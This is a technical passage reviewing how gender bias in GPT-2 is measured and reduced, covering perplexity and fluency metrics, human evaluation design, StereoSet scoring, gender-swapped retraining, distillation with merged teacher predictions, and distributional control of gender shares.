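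The scorer's bias can affect the result. GPT-2 large tends to assign higher probability to StereoSet's stereotypical options, so it will probably give a higher perplexity to a fluent sentence about a female mechanic than to the same sentence about a male one. If perplexity rises after debiasing, part of the rise may come from the generated text being less stereotypical, as intended.

A few broken texts can dominate an average. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 50 and one has 5,000, the mean is 99.5, although the median is still 50. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem, with an average of 230 ± 263 over five runs for one model and 521 ± 176 for another. They traced the high variance to very large values in a single group of professions, and called the measure "at best a noisy" one. Reporting the median and the share of texts above a high cut-off would distinguish a model whose texts are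 all slightly worse from one that occasionally produces broken text. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding identifying marks in generated text, reports the median as well as the mean, and includes perplexity only because it is customary in that field.

Generated-text perplexity also varies greatly between studies. Unmodified GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 54.04 in Gupta and colleagues' study and 11.35 in Yang and colleagues'. The two teams used different prompts and scorers, and Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from at most 40 candidate tokens at each step, which excludes most of the improbable words.

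Neither kind of perplexity is a good test of relevance. Held-out perplexity is computed without generating any continuations, so it cannot measure whether a continuation fits its prompt. Generated-text perplexity may rise where a continuation changes the subject, if the scorer also receives the prompt. But once the new subject is established, the words that follow are as predictable as any others.

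Held-out perplexity is also hard to apply to methods that add text to the prompt. Some of these leave GPT-2's weights unchanged and put a trigger phrase, a sequence of tokens chosen by an automated search, before every prompt. Without the phrase, the test would measure the original GPT-2. With the phrase before each Wikipedia passage, it would measure how well GPT-2 predicts an encyclopedia article after a string of unrelated words, and the result would depend on the length of the passages. Gupta and colleagues left the held-out column blank for this method. Researchers have to measure its effect on quality from the generated text.

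### Perplexity and human judgement

Recent studies disagree about how well the perplexity of generated text tracks its fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used prompts, fine-tuning or changes to internal activity to make newer language models write about a chosen subject, then had another language model rate the fluency of the results. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0, so ranking the combinations by perplexity did not help predict their ranking by fluency. Some text had low perplexity because it repeated the same sentence rather than because it was fluent, and some high-perplexity text was original and well written.

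*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more orderly relationship, in which text with higher perplexity tended to get lower ratings from a language model on all 11 qualities, including fluency. Both studies depend on a model's ratings. Macocco and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings of about 1,200 texts and found reasonable agreement on fluency.

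The closest evidence for debiasing comes from Yang and colleagues, who had people rate text from GPT-2 and two debiased versions of it. The three systems ranked in the same order for fluency as for perplexity. Three systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is compatible with the correlation of 0. Perplexity detects damage that makes text improbable, such as wrong words and broken grammar, but misses damage that makes text more predictable. We don't know in advance which kind a debiasing method will cause, so perplexity needs to be used with a second measure.

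### Repetition and variety

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. In Macocco and colleagues' study, the ratio correlated with rated fluency at 0.81. They caution that it may be less useful for methods whose damage is subtler than endless repetition, and many debiasing methods are probably like that. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, so the original and debiased models should generate continuations of equal length.

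A model can have a high ratio within each text and still write the same text every time. Self-BLEU tests for this by measuring how many word sequences each text shares with the others. It is 1 if all texts are identical. One trained model in Franca and Tong's comparison had a perplexity of 19.3, close to that of real web pages, but a Self-BLEU of 0.545, compared with 0.050 for the real pages. Debiasing could cause the same problem if it led the model to give every person it describes the same job.

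MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and gives a score of up to 1. The repeated list of common tokens, which did so well on perplexity, scored 0.004. BOLD's Wikipedia sentences could serve as the human collection, but they contain gender imbalances, so successful debiasing may slightly lower the score.

### Measuring relevance

The quickest way to measure relevance is to calculate the similarity between the prompt and its continuation. Macocco and colleagues turned both into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them. Averaged over many texts, this similarity correlated at 0.83 with another model's ratings of how well the text followed its prompt.

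Similarity to the prompt can be a misleading measure of relevance for a single text. "I don't have secrets to share" is very similar to the prompt "Tell a secret" but is a refusal. A continuation that only repeated the prompt would get a nearly perfect score. A natural continuation can also score low, since "The woman worked as a" can lead to a sentence about bridges or tax law that shares little meaning with the prompt. Similarity is more informative with longer prompts such as BOLD's, which name a profession that the text should stay on.

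A language model can instead read both the prompt and the continuation and give a rating. Macocco and colleagues' judge rated relevance too highly, giving the top mark to 72% of texts. When one model was asked to "explain a belief", it defined the word "belief", and the judge accepted this answer but people marked it down. Judges also differ in ability. Franca and Tong tried four, and three of them ranked every nonsense generator below every trained model. The fourth often rated both texts in a pair as bad and could barely tell them apart. Before trusting a judge's ratings, a researcher can quickly test it on some scrambled sentences and some continuations attached to the wrong prompts.

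People can judge relevance directly. Gupta and colleagues asked annotators "Does the generation fit the prompt?", but this was one of six points, including grammar and coherence, that annotators considered when giving a single mark out of 6. A low mark could therefore mean either broken English or good English about the wrong subject. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) assessed language quality and relevance separately in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*. Two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers to questions about films, with one answer in each pair from Llama 2 and the other from a debiased version of it.

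| | Original better | Debiased better | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 39 | 35 | 22 | 3 |
| Relevance | 31 | 50 | 17 | 2 |

The paper's text describes 39 and 35 as counts of fluent answers, but the last two columns show that they count preferences. The difference in fluency could easily be due to chance. If the models were equally relevant, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 31 would occur in about 1 in 20 experiments, so this is only weak evidence of a gain in relevance. A single quality score would have combined the fluency and relevance results.

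### Designing a human test

A sound test starts with a random sample of prompts. For each prompt, the researcher generates one continuation with the original model and one with the debiased model, using the same sampling settings and length. Several annotators then rate the continuations in shuffled order, without knowing which model produced each one. They should rate fluency, relevance and bias in separate questions, so that dislike of a sexist sentence does not lower its fluency rating.

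Yang and colleagues followed much of this design. Three annotators, who did not know which model wrote each text, rated 200 texts per model on separate five-point scales for fluency and bias, but did not rate relevance. They first took a two-hour course on biased language and had to pass a quiz. Yang and colleagues told them to ignore sentences that broke off at the length limit, which would otherwise have lowered every model's scores.

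Researchers should also report how far the annotators agreed. The usual figure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if the annotators rated independently. Suppose two people each call 90% of texts fluent and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Yang and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.63, and Raj and colleagues 0.76. Gupta and colleagues collected three ratings per text but kept only texts on which at least two annotators agreed. This makes the remaining ratings more consistent but removes the difficult cases, where small losses of quality are most likely to occur.

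Small tests can detect only large differences. With 100 pairs and no ties, any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is compatible with equal quality. Franca and Tong had nine people make 300 comparisons among 12 models and real web text, using 35-word openings. Two models came out ahead of the real text, so the researchers treat the ratings as broad tiers.

### The language-modelling score and ICAT

StereoSet has its own measure of quality, the language-modelling score. This is the percentage of cases in which a model gives a higher probability to a meaningful option, whether stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, than to the unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues average it over the target terms, as they do with the stereotype score. A perfect model scores 100 and random choice scores 50.

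The language-modelling score is an easy test, because a model can recognise that it is nonsense to say girls "tend to be more fish than boys" and still write badly. For one of the debiased versions of GPT-2 that Yang and colleagues tested, the score fell only from 68.85 to 68.74, while the human rating for fluency fell from 4.03 to 2.03 out of 5. The score is useful for detecting severe damage to the weights, but a stable score is poor evidence that the model still writes well.

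Nadeem and colleagues combine it with the stereotype score in the idealized context association test score, or ICAT:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}=LMS\times\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

$LMS$ is the language-modelling score and $SS$ is the stereotype score. The formula is designed so that an ideal model scores 100, a model that always prefers the stereotype (or always the anti-stereotype) scores 0, and a model that chooses at random scores 50.

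The product allows a gain in one part to hide a loss in the other. Suppose debiasing changes the scores as follows:

| | Language-modelling score | Stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 92 | 62 | 69.9 |
| After | 85 | 55 | 76.5 |

ICAT rises by 6.6 points even though the model now prefers the unrelated option in 15% of cases, up from 8%. With a stereotype score of 55, the language-modelling score could fall to 77.7 before ICAT dropped below its starting value. Because of the third condition, a model with a language-modelling score of 95 and a stereotype score of 75 gets an ICAT of 47.5, less than a model that picks its answers at random.

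Published results also show that a model can have a higher ICAT despite a lower language-modelling score. On StereoSet's profession items, *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, reports a language-modelling score of 75.2 for that model and 78.4 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Galactica had the higher ICAT, 64.3 against 57.5, because its stereotype score was lower, at 57.2 against 63.4.

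*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) still describes ICAT as the main metric for StereoSet. Yang and colleagues also report an "ICAT", but they leave out the language-modelling score, which they list separately, so their figures are not comparable with those from the original formula. If a debiasing study reports both component scores, readers can calculate either version and see whether an improvement came with a loss of language quality.

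## Retraining on gender-swapped text

GPT-2 learned its associations between gender and work from human-written text, and further training on more balanced text can weaken them. An easy way to produce such text is to have a program swap the gendered words in existing sentences, turning "He is a doctor" into "She is a doctor". Researchers then fine-tune the model on the result. The new sentences need no labels, because the training task is still to predict the next token. The technique's usual name, counterfactual data augmentation, comes from *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), which appeared a year before GPT-2.

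### Making the swapped text

The procedure starts with a list of word pairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) used pairs such as "he" and "she", "husband" and "wife", and "spokesman" and "spokeswoman". Gupta and colleagues added contractions and possessives such as "he's" and "mother's", which a program looking for exact matches would otherwise skip. Neutral job titles are left off the list because swapping "nurse" and "engineer" along with the pronouns would turn "She is a nurse" into "He is an engineer", which is still a stereotype.

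The program then replaces every listed word in a text. Replacing only some of them would produce sentences such as "He is a mother of two". After that, the researcher decides what to do with the originals. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about doctors, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she":

| Training text | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 |
| Swapped versions only | 20 | 80 |
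| Originals and swapped versions | 100 | 100 |
| A random half of the sentences swapped | about 50 | about 50 |

Training on the swapped versions alone reverses the imbalance. This may correct a model that already favours "he", but it can also leave the model favouring "she". Most researchers who have tested the method on GPT-2 train on both versions, but every sentence then appears twice in nearly the same words. To avoid this, *It's All in the Name* (2019) proposes swapping about half of the texts and keeping the rest as they are.

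The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. Xie and Lukasiewicz retrained all of GPT-2 small's weights in about seven hours on one graphics processor. In the balanced text, "doctor" follows "he" as often as it follows "she", and a sentence about a doctor continues with "he" as often as with "she". The method can therefore change both what the model generates about men and women and how often it generates text about each. It also removes associations that nobody would call bias, because the balanced text pairs "He grew a beard" with "She grew a beard".

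### Where swapping fails

A program that changes pronouns but not names produces texts in which the two no longer match. Gupta and colleagues checked 500 of their swapped texts by hand and found errors in 22 (4.4%), mostly mismatches of this kind. One was about a baseball pitcher: "Onelki Garcia had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit".

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* avoids such errors by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so "Elizabeth" remains a queen instead of becoming a king. But names indicate gender too, so any stereotype in the sentences about Elizabeth stays in the training data. *It's All in the Name* instead swaps first names along with the pronouns, using US Social Security records to pair male and female names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender.

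Other errors come from words with more than one meaning or counterpart. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". A program can choose correctly if it first labels each word's part of speech, but that does not help with words like "bachelor". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) found that swapping words with a widely used list turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The same list lacked "himself" and "herself", so a sentence about Laura teaching herself to program became one about Anthony teaching "herself".

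Tokpo and Calders trained a model to do the swapping instead. They began with sentences from the word-list method and used one language model to find words that did not fit their context and another to replace them. A classifier then removed sentences whose gender had not changed. The remaining pairs of original and corrected sentences served as training data for the new swapping model. To compare the methods, they measured the perplexity of the swapped texts with a distilled GPT-2:

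| Version of the text | Short biographies | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 100.8 |
| Word list | 72.8 | 104.6 |
| Word list with paired names | 59.8 | 109.5 |
| Trained swapping model | 59.7 | 92.8 |

For the biographies, pairing the names removed most of the increase in perplexity, and the trained model lowered it by only another 0.1. For the comments, the trained model's text had a lower perplexity than the originals, probably because the model also corrected spelling and grammar. It sometimes changed the meaning too, turning one nurse's bachelor's degree into a master's and a book called "Eat This Again" into "Eat That Again". Tokpo and Calders used the swapped text to train classifiers and word vectors rather than GPT-2, so the effect of cleaner swaps on GPT-2's writing remains unknown.

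The method suits English better than languages that mark gender on more words. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports errors in 25.5% of 200 swapped sentences in Maltese, where verbs and adjectives must also agree with the person's gender. Even in English, an error rate of 4.4% leaves many thousands of faulty texts in a large collection. GPT-2 could learn from them that "Mark" and "she" may refer to the same person.

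### Correcting the teacher's predictions

Gupta and colleagues combined swapped text with distillation. Their teacher was GPT-2 small, and the student was either a six-layer DistilGPT-2 or another copy of GPT-2 small. In ordinary distillation, the student minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t\Big[-\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

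where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $P_\theta$ is the student's distribution. The first term is large if the student gives the actual next token a low probability. The second is large if the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's over the whole vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight.

A student model can pick up bias from both its training text and its teacher. Adding gender-swapped text balances the training examples. To correct the teacher's predictions, Gupta and colleagues ran the teacher on each text and its swapped version, for example "She works as a" and "He works as a", and merged the two sets of predictions. The student then learned to match the merged probabilities.

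They tried four rules for merging. Let $z$ be the logarithm of a token's probability after the original text and $z'$ its logarithm after the swapped text. Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.10 after "she" and 0.01 after "he", so the logarithms are −2.303 and −4.605. The merged probabilities may not add up to one, so the program rescales them. The last column shows the effect of this step, assuming that "engineer" has the opposite probabilities, 0.01 and 0.10, and that every other token has the same probability in both contexts.

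| Rule | Merged logarithm | "Nurse" before rescaling | "Nurse" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | $\max(z,z')$ | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| mean | $(z+z')/2$ | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| expMean | $\log\frac{e^{z}+e^{z'}}{2}$ | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| swap | $z'$ | 0.010 after "she", 0.100 after "he" | unchanged |

With max, mean and expMean, the student's target for "nurse" is the same after "she" and "he", but the rules differ in how likely they make the word. Max keeps a word likely for both genders if it was likely for either, while mean does so only if it was likely for both. ExpMean takes the plain average of the two probabilities. Swap reverses the gap between the genders without changing its size, which can offset the original bias the student learns from unswapped text.

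Merging requires lining up the two texts token by token. This is awkward with GPT-2 because its vocabulary has separate tokens for "he" with and without a preceding space or a capital letter, and it may split one word of a pair into more tokens than the other. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped sequences of tokens rather than words and kept track of the matching positions.

Merging cannot change the teacher's prediction for the first gendered word in a text. After an opening such as "An animator is an artist who", the original and swapped contexts are identical, so all four rules return the teacher's own probabilities for "he" and "she". Training on swapped text addresses this case because the student sees the same opening followed by each pronoun. The published rules also make no exception for pronouns. The teacher predicts "his" after "He finished" and "her" after "She finished", so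 a student trained on the merged prediction could learn to write "He finished her work" when both pronouns refer to the same person. The loss on the actual text counteracts this, but Gupta and colleagues did not report how often it happened.

### Bias and perplexity after retraining

Gupta and colleagues trained on a tenth of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About 78% of the passages contained words from the list, and the researchers added a swapped version of each of these. They made three training passes through the data, each taking five to eight hours on eight graphics processors.

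They measured bias with the equitability ratio on BOLD's profession prompts. The table gives the average ratio over 18 groups of professions, the ratio for the most unequal group, and held-out perplexity on WikiText-2. The first row is for a DistilGPT-2 that they distilled from the same passages without debiasing.

| DistilGPT-2 | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
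| No debiasing | 0.492 | 0.237 | 40.88 |
| Merging only: mean | 0.499 | 0.242 | 40.91 |
| Merging only: max | 0.565 | 0.313 | 41.11 |
| Merging only: expMean | 0.576 | 0.321 | 41.11 |
| Merging only: swap | 0.587 | 0.303 | 41.22 |
| Swapped text only | 0.748 | 0.497 | 40.93 |
| Swapped text and expMean | 0.892 | 0.693 | 41.73 |
| Swapped text and max | 0.901 | 0.713 | 41.73 |

Training on swapped text reduced bias far more than merging did, as expected given that most of the prompts mention no gender. On its own, it raised the average ratio by half and perplexity by only 0.1%. Combining it with max brought the ratio to 0.901 and raised perplexity by 2.1%. The perplexity of generated text rose by 6%, from 80.6 to 85.4. This is a very good trade-off for anyone who has to distil the model anyway.

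Debiasing GPT-2 small meant retraining a finished model. Gupta and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning, in which the model learns from the original and swapped texts without a teacher model.

| GPT-2 small | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.17 |
| Merging only: max | 0.489 | 0.268 | 26.97 |
| Swapped text only, with the teacher | 0.821 | 0.598 | 26.60 |
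| Swapped text and max | 0.884 | 0.687 | 27.61 |
| Plain fine-tuning on both versions | 0.899 | 0.673 | 28.56 |

Distillation with swapped text and max raised perplexity by 9.7%, compared with 13.5% for plain fine-tuning. The two methods reduced the gap equally well, since the difference between 0.884 and 0.899 is within the variation between runs. The teacher therefore helped preserve the model's ability to predict human text but did not help remove more bias. Plain fine-tuning is much easier to set up, and some users may find the extra 3.8 percentage points acceptable.

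Merging alone made GPT-2 small worse on both measures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the loss on the actual text dominated the training, so the model kept learning the gender imbalance in the unswapped passages. This result is a reason to add swapped text when retraining GPT-2 small with a corrected teacher.

These ratios measure the number of texts about each gender, not their content. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the jobs or the regard in texts about each gender. The improvement did not extend to their tests of word representations and job classification.

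### How much of the perplexity rise is due to debiasing

Gupta and colleagues don't report results for a copy of GPT-2 small retrained on the same passages without debiasing. Further training on a tenth of the data can shift a model's predictions, so the rise in perplexity from 25.17 to 27.61 may be partly due to retraining itself. They do include this control for DistilGPT-2, so its 2.1% rise is a better estimate of how much debiasing alone reduces fluency.

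The merging experiments suggest that retraining accounts for much of the rise in GPT-2 small's perplexity. When the model was retrained with max merging but no swapped text, perplexity rose by 1.80 points, about three quarters of the rise with both changes, and the model became more biased. The same treatment raised DistilGPT-2's perplexity by only 0.23 points over its control. If merging has a similarly small effect on GPT-2 small, most of the 1.80 points came from retraining. A control for GPT-2 small might also have had a lower equitability ratio than the original model, in which case the published figures understate the effect of debiasing.

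Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, come closest to comparing further training with and without gender-swapped text. They trained GPT-2 small further on a tenth of English Wikipedia in two separate runs. One run used the original text plus swapped versions. The other used no swapping but increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On part of WikiText-2, perplexity worsened from 30.2 to 35.3 with swapping and to 37.4 without it. Further training on Wikipedia can therefore worsen perplexity at least as much without swapping as with it, although the added dropout may explain some of the rise to 37.4.

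The choice of retraining text has a large effect. Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned all of GPT-2 small's weights on three collections, swapping the same word pairs in each. These are results from single runs:

| Text used for swapping | Held-out perplexity | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 29.7 | 62.7 | 91.0 |
| Wikipedia, short passages | 80.5 | 61.3 | 90.2 |
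| Wikipedia, blocks of 1,024 tokens | 56.5 | 61.7 | 90.2 |
| OpenWebText, blocks of 1,024 tokens | 38.3 | 62.4 | 90.6 |

Retraining on short Wikipedia passages nearly tripled perplexity, while retraining on long blocks of OpenWebText raised it by only 29%. The Wikipedia passages averaged about 107 tokens, so the model got little training on longer contexts, but the test used up to 992 tokens at a time. OpenWebText also resembles GPT-2's original training data. Long passages of similar text are therefore the better choice for preserving fluency. The language-modelling score barely changed in any of these runs, so it would not have revealed the rise in perplexity.

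Short passages lowered the stereotype score slightly more. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest this is because a swapped word has more influence on the training loss when fewer other tokens surround it. But the three scores differ too little for single runs to show whether passage length caused the difference.

The stereotype score did not fall by more than 1.4 points in any of these runs. Xie and Lukasiewicz measured an average fall from 62.65 to 61.88 over five runs with short passages, while Meade and colleagues, using the same word pairs and also Wikipedia, saw a rise to 64.02. Gupta and colleagues' large gains in equitability do not contradict this, because swapping directly equalises the number of male and female words, which the ratio measures. StereoSet instead tests associations between people and traits, and many of its items are faulty. Still, the evidence that swapping makes GPT-2 less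 stereotyped is much weaker than the evidence that it makes the model write about women and men equally often.

Researchers can easily build a proper control by training a second copy of GPT-2 on the unswapped text, with the same settings and number of training steps. They can then compare the debiased model with both that copy and the original. Even then, some of the remaining difference may be harmless, because WikiText-2 has the gender imbalance of Wikipedia articles.

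### How people rated the text

Gupta and colleagues also asked people to judge the writing. They drew 300 prompts at random and collected a continuation of each from the original GPT-2 small, the debiased version and a trigger-phrase method. Four volunteers, all proficient in English and familiar with language models, ranked the three texts for each prompt from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) and rated each text separately from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent).

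| | Original GPT-2 small | Debiased GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, out of 3 | 2.55 | 2.34 |
| Average quality rating, out of 6 | 3.01 | 2.71 |

Gupta and colleagues call the quality of the two models similar. The difference of 0.30 is small beside the standard deviation of about 1.05 within each model's ratings, so readers of a single text would often not notice the loss. But the loss is probably not due to chance, since with 300 texts per model the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. The researchers discarded texts on which no two annotators agreed, but even if only half had remained, it would be about 2.5.

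The automatic scores gave no clear evidence of a loss in fluency. Generated-text perplexity was 54.0 for the original model and 57.2 for the debiased one, but the original model's figure varied by 14.2 between runs. The volunteers gave only a single rating for quality, so it is unclear whether grammar or relevance got worse. They also knew what the research was about.

In three of the six published samples from the debiased model, the continuation starts with what looks like a fragment of a word, as in "Military logistics was already practiced in ersed in Persia". None of the five samples from the original model has this problem. That is too few samples to draw a conclusion, and a stray space at the end of a prompt can cause the same fault in the original GPT-2. The ratings didn't include a control model retrained without debiasing, so they don't show that the swapped text caused the loss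 either.

### Letting a larger model rewrite the sentences

If unnatural training text contributes to the loss of fluency, more natural sentences should reduce that loss. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* with a method called Context-CDA. They first swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary. They then used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, aiming to preserve its meaning.

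Text from a larger model can be hard for a small one to learn from, so Parihar and colleagues filtered it by semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. For each rewritten sentence, they sampled several rephrasings and grouped those that implied each other. With groups $C_1,\dots,C_k$ for a sentence $x$, the entropy is approximately

$$SE(x)\approx-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(C_j\mid x)$$

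where the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is 0. If they fall into two equally likely groups, it is 0.69. Parihar and colleagues calculated the entropy with the small model that they wanted to debias, removed the 30% of sentences with the highest values, and fine-tuned the small model on the rest.

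| GPT-2 | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| Plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA reduced the language-modelling score by 2.2 points, compared with 7.9 for plain swapping, and brought the stereotype score slightly closer to 50. The rewritten text therefore seems to have preserved GPT-2's tendency to favour sensible sentences much better than plain swapping did. Plain swapping was closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs, but only by about two of that test's 262 gender items. Parihar and colleagues describe Context-CDA as debiasing without a loss of language ability, which overstates the result for GPT-2, given the 2.2-point drop.

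These figures are comparable only with one another. The original GPT-2 has a language-modelling score of 77.46 here but 91.01 in the studies by Meade and colleagues and by Xie and Lukasiewicz, so the scoring procedures must differ. Parihar and colleagues' table also includes two debiasing methods that need no retraining, with the same GPT-2 scores as in the earlier studies but the methods' names swapped. The table therefore cannot show whether Context-CDA beats these two methods.

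All these scores come from the model's choices between given sentences, not from ratings of open-ended text. The other experiments used classification tasks and next-token predictions. In the next-token test, Parihar and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of StereoSet sentences and counted the male and female words among the 20 most probable words from a gendered list. The most common result was 7 male and 13 female words for the original GPT-2, and it changed only slightly, to 8 and 12, after either plain swapping or Context-CDA.

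Rewriting also loses the main advantage of swapping, which is that the two versions of a sentence differ only in gender. When Llama adds context to a sentence about a woman, it may introduce stereotypes by adding details it would not add for a man. A researcher could check for this by having Llama rewrite both versions and comparing the additions. The experiment also needs a GPT-2 fine-tuned on unswapped news commentary, because some of the 7.9 points lost with plain swapping may have come from the news text rather than the swapping.

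## Training toward a chosen share of women and men

Training on gender-swapped text moves GPT-2 towards equal numbers of texts about women and men, but it doesn't let the researcher set the exact share and may change the model in other ways. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method that lets the researcher choose the share in advance. The method treats this share as a constraint, finds the distribution of texts that meets it while staying as close as possible to GPT-2's own, and trains a copy of GPT-2 to sample from that distribution. The constraint applies only to how often the model writes about women and doesn't target what it writes about them.

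### Finding the closest distribution

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes the text $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. If half of the texts should be about women, the new distribution $p$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\phi(x)\right]=0.5$$

Many distributions do, including one that only ever produces two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model:

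$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and large if $p$ often produces texts that the original model would almost never write. The closest distribution that meets the constraint is an exponentially tilted version of the original:

$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

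Tilting multiplies the probability of every text about a woman by the same factor, $e^{\lambda}$. Dividing by $Z$ then makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can write only ten biographies, all equally likely, and one of them is about a woman. For her biography to make up half of the output, its weight must equal the combined weight of the other nine, so $e^{\lambda}=9$ and $\lambda=2.20$.

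| | Original probability | Factor | Product | Divided by $Z=1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's biography | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Each of the nine men's biographies | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

The divergence from the original is 0.51. A model that wrote the woman's biography half the time and one particular man's the other half would also meet the constraint, but its divergence would be 1.61. Minimising the divergence therefore preserves the variety of the original texts.

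GPT-2 can write too many texts to list, so Khalifa and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from 20,000 samples. They adjusted it until the squared error between the reweighted share and the target fell below 0.01. With a single constraint, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so the distribution they then trained towards may have contained only about 40% women.

### Training a model to sample from it

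The tilted formula gives a score to a complete text, but GPT-2 has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists. The last step is therefore to train a copy of the model, $\pi_\theta$, whose next-token probabilities produce roughly the right distribution. The program draws a text $x$ from a sampling model $q$ and updates the copy's weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

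Here $\eta$ is the step size. The update makes the sampled text more probable, and the fraction determines by how much. At first $q$ is the original model, so the fraction is $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. In the example above, this means fine-tuning the model on text it generated, with the woman's biography counted nine times. Once the copy is closer to the target distribution than $q$ is, it replaces $q$ as the sampling model. More of the samples are then about women, and the fractions become more equal. The procedure needs no human-written training text, only a way to tell whether a text is about a woman.

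### The biography experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 small model that they had fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They used the proportion of female pronouns in a text to decide whether it was about a woman. By this rule, 7.4% of the model's biographies were about women. After training towards 50%, the share was 35.6% in the paper's text and 36.7% in its results table, both about two thirds of the way to the target.

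Pronouns are a rough guide to gender in 40-token texts because some of the published samples, such as one introducing a musician called Berry Gibson, end before any pronoun appears. If the rule counts such texts as not being about women, a measured share of 50% would not mean equal numbers of women and men.

The same method can handle several constraints at once, with a separate $\lambda$ for each. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four professional fields, which they identified with word lists:

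| Field | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

In four other experiments, they required every biography to be about one field and half of them to be about women:

| Required field | In that field after training | About women after training |
|---|---|---|
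| Sports | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The share of women rose from 7.4% in every case but stayed well below half. Science, the rarest field in the original model's output, had the worst results on both measures.

A further test suggests why the trained models fall short. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts with GPT-2 small, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and used most of them for ordinary fine-tuning. The model was best at predicting the held-out texts when only 56% of its own output contained the word. That share rose further only when the model memorised the training texts. GPT-2 therefore seems to have difficulty learning a property of whole texts without losing some of its general ability.

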